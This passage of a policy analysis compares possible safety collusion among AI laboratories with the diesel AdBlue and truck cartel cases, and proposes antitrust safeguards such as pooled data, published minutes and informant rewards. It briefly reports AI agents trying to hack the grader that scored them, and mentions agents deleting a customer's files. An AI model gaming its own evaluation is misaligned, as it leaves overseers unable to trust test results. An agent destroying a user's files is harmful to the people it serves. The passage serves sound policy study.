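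OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators, made just after Anthropic's, is a more concrete example. The two companies had already been in talks, so OpenAI may have been matching a rival or following up on something they had discussed, and the public record is consistent with both explanations.

Commercial competition can also discourage caution. Huamani reported that senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

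The *Buist* lawsuit does not allege collusion to limit safety. The subscribers complain of slower improvement, not of less testing or monitoring, and they accept that each company may slow down for safety if it decides alone. Their complaint therefore neither supports nor rules out the existence of an agreement with terms like the four hypothetical clauses.

### Where the comparison with diesels breaks down

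Diesel emissions have a standard unit of measurement and a legal limit. The Commission could use the limit to define over-fulfilment, and economists could use road-test data to estimate how many litres too small the AdBlue tanks were. No comparable unit exists for the danger of losing control of an AI model. According to Felstead, Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release.

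Members of an AI cartel would find it hard to agree on a level of safety they could not measure, so they would more likely agree on things they can count, such as weeks of testing or the share of actions that monitors review. A competition authority would find harm even harder to prove than in the diesel cases. In Europe it could avoid having to prove harm by treating the agreement as a restriction by object.

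An AI model may also try to cheat on its own test, which a diesel engine could not do. Diesels passed in the laboratory and polluted on the road because the test was lenient or because their makers had cheated. Amodei wrote that in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, the AI agents themselves tried to hack into the "grader" that assessed their performance. Every member of an agreement could therefore pass a common standard based on such tests without showing much about its models.

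Buyers probably care about some kinds of safety and not others. A bank has good reason to pay more for a model that keeps customers' data secret, or for an agent that doesn't delete the bank's files. It has much less reason to pay for slightly lower odds that a stranger will use the same model to make a weapon. An agreement to limit data protection would therefore resemble a cartel that lets its members escape a costly contest for buyers. Laboratories that agreed to limit weapons safeguards would more likely be trying to share blame and avoid regulation, as in the penalty explanation of the AdBlue case. The bank might even benefit from weaker weapons safeguards through lower prices and fewer refusals, as car buyers gained luggage space in the AdBlue case.

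The small number of laboratories makes coordination easier. On 12 September 2026 the leaders of four of them publicly endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, apparently without a meeting. Researchers also move between companies. Felstead cites work on cooperation between AI developers by Amanda Askell, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff who know how a former employer tests its models can predict what it will do next and tell their new managers.

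Other conditions make a cartel harder to sustain. The four laboratories "rarely agree on anything", as Berkowitz put it, and have feuded for years. Chinese developers could win customers from a group that let its products fall behind. If Amodei is right about recruitment, laboratories employ many people who joined for the safety work and would object to a secret agreement to do less of it, whereas the engineers who agreed on small AdBlue tanks had no obvious reason to object.

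The biggest practical difference is how quickly an agreement among AI laboratories could cause harm. The truck case took almost six years from MAN's application for immunity to the first fines. If AI capabilities double every few months, an agreement that delays a safeguard by half a year could cause harm and end before an authority opens an investigation. A fine would still deter future agreements, but authorities would need to detect this kind of collusion much earlier to prevent the harm.

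### Safeguards that the earlier cases suggest

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a study of how laboratories could make claims that others can check, argued that joint work between laboratories can benefit customers and build trust if suitable antitrust procedures are in place. It also warned against using that goal as cover for practices that harm customers. The emissions and recycling cases suggest five possible procedures.

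| Safeguard | Failing it addresses | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body collects data and releases only totals | The German carmakers exchanged figures for individual models | With few members, each can subtract its own figure from the total |
| Published minutes | The truck makers settled launch dates where no haulier could object | Conversations before and after the meeting |
| A regulator in the room | A joint industry answer can hide the fact that one company has a working device | Anything the regulator does not understand or does not want to stop |
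| An expiry date | The silence about recycling had no planned end and lasted fifteen years | Automatic renewal |
| Rewards for informants | The truck cartel ran for more than thirteen years before a member confessed | Agreements that nobody involved believes to be illegal |

The value of an outside body depends on what it collects. If four laboratories report how many malicious biology questions they received and the body shares the total, a member can subtract its own number and learn something about its rivals' users, but almost nothing about their next products. The total would also replace a convenient assumption about misuse with a figure based on real usage. Release dates are different, because a laboratory could use even an average to judge whether it has time to wait.

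Embedded evaluators could create a new way for competitors to learn each other's secrets. An organisation with staff in several laboratories will know about each company's unreleased models, and a careless remark could reveal to one laboratory what its rivals are not allowed to tell it. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor answers to a public authority. A private evaluator would need separate teams for competing laboratories, a ban on sharing the laboratories' plans, and a clear right to report dangers to the government.

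Published minutes are most useful when they record which proposals the members rejected, and why. A reader who sees that the group considered monitoring 5% of actions and settled on 2% can ask who objected. Minutes that list only the result would have made the AdBlue agreement look like any other specification. Full minutes of a discussion about jailbreaks would teach attackers how to use them, but the group could delay or remove the technical details and still publish its decisions about dates, costs and levels of effort.

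A regulator helps only if it understands the technology and is willing to refuse. Officials encouraged American carmakers to cooperate on pollution control and later sued them for how they did it. Mascellino reported that President Trump said, when he signed the accord, that AI companies should police themselves. An official who attended meetings with that view might lend them authority without checking anything. The regulator should also hear from each laboratory separately, so that one with a working safeguard can say so.

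Expiry dates need to match the pace of the technology. Two years would be a short agreement for truck makers, but in AI it would span six doublings, at one every four months. An expiry date alone is not enough, because the parties can keep renewing the agreement, as American carmakers did with their 1955 patent licence. Each renewal should require new evidence that the restriction is still necessary, and the agreement should lapse without it.

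Rewards for informants are the only one of these safeguards that addresses secrecy. Immunity from fines gives companies a reason to confess, but the German carmakers' threat of exclusion from joint research could have kept a member quiet. Laboratories that depend on each other's security warnings might similarly fear losing them. Rewarding individual employees would avoid that problem, but they would need to know what to report. An engineer may recognise that an agreement to fix prices is illegal but see nothing wrong with one to cap monitoring.

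American authorities could explain the difference in new guidance. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on replacing the guidelines they had withdrawn. By then or soon afterwards, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation without being sure how much the law let them share, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Lawfare suggested that fear of the law may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models in a joint evaluation in 2025.

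One expert quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred guidance to an exemption because officials can amend guidance more easily as the technology changes. Officials could start by explaining, for example, that laboratories may pool reports of attacks and agree on a minimum test that anyone can exceed, but may not tell each other when they will introduce a safeguard or how little monitoring they intend to do.
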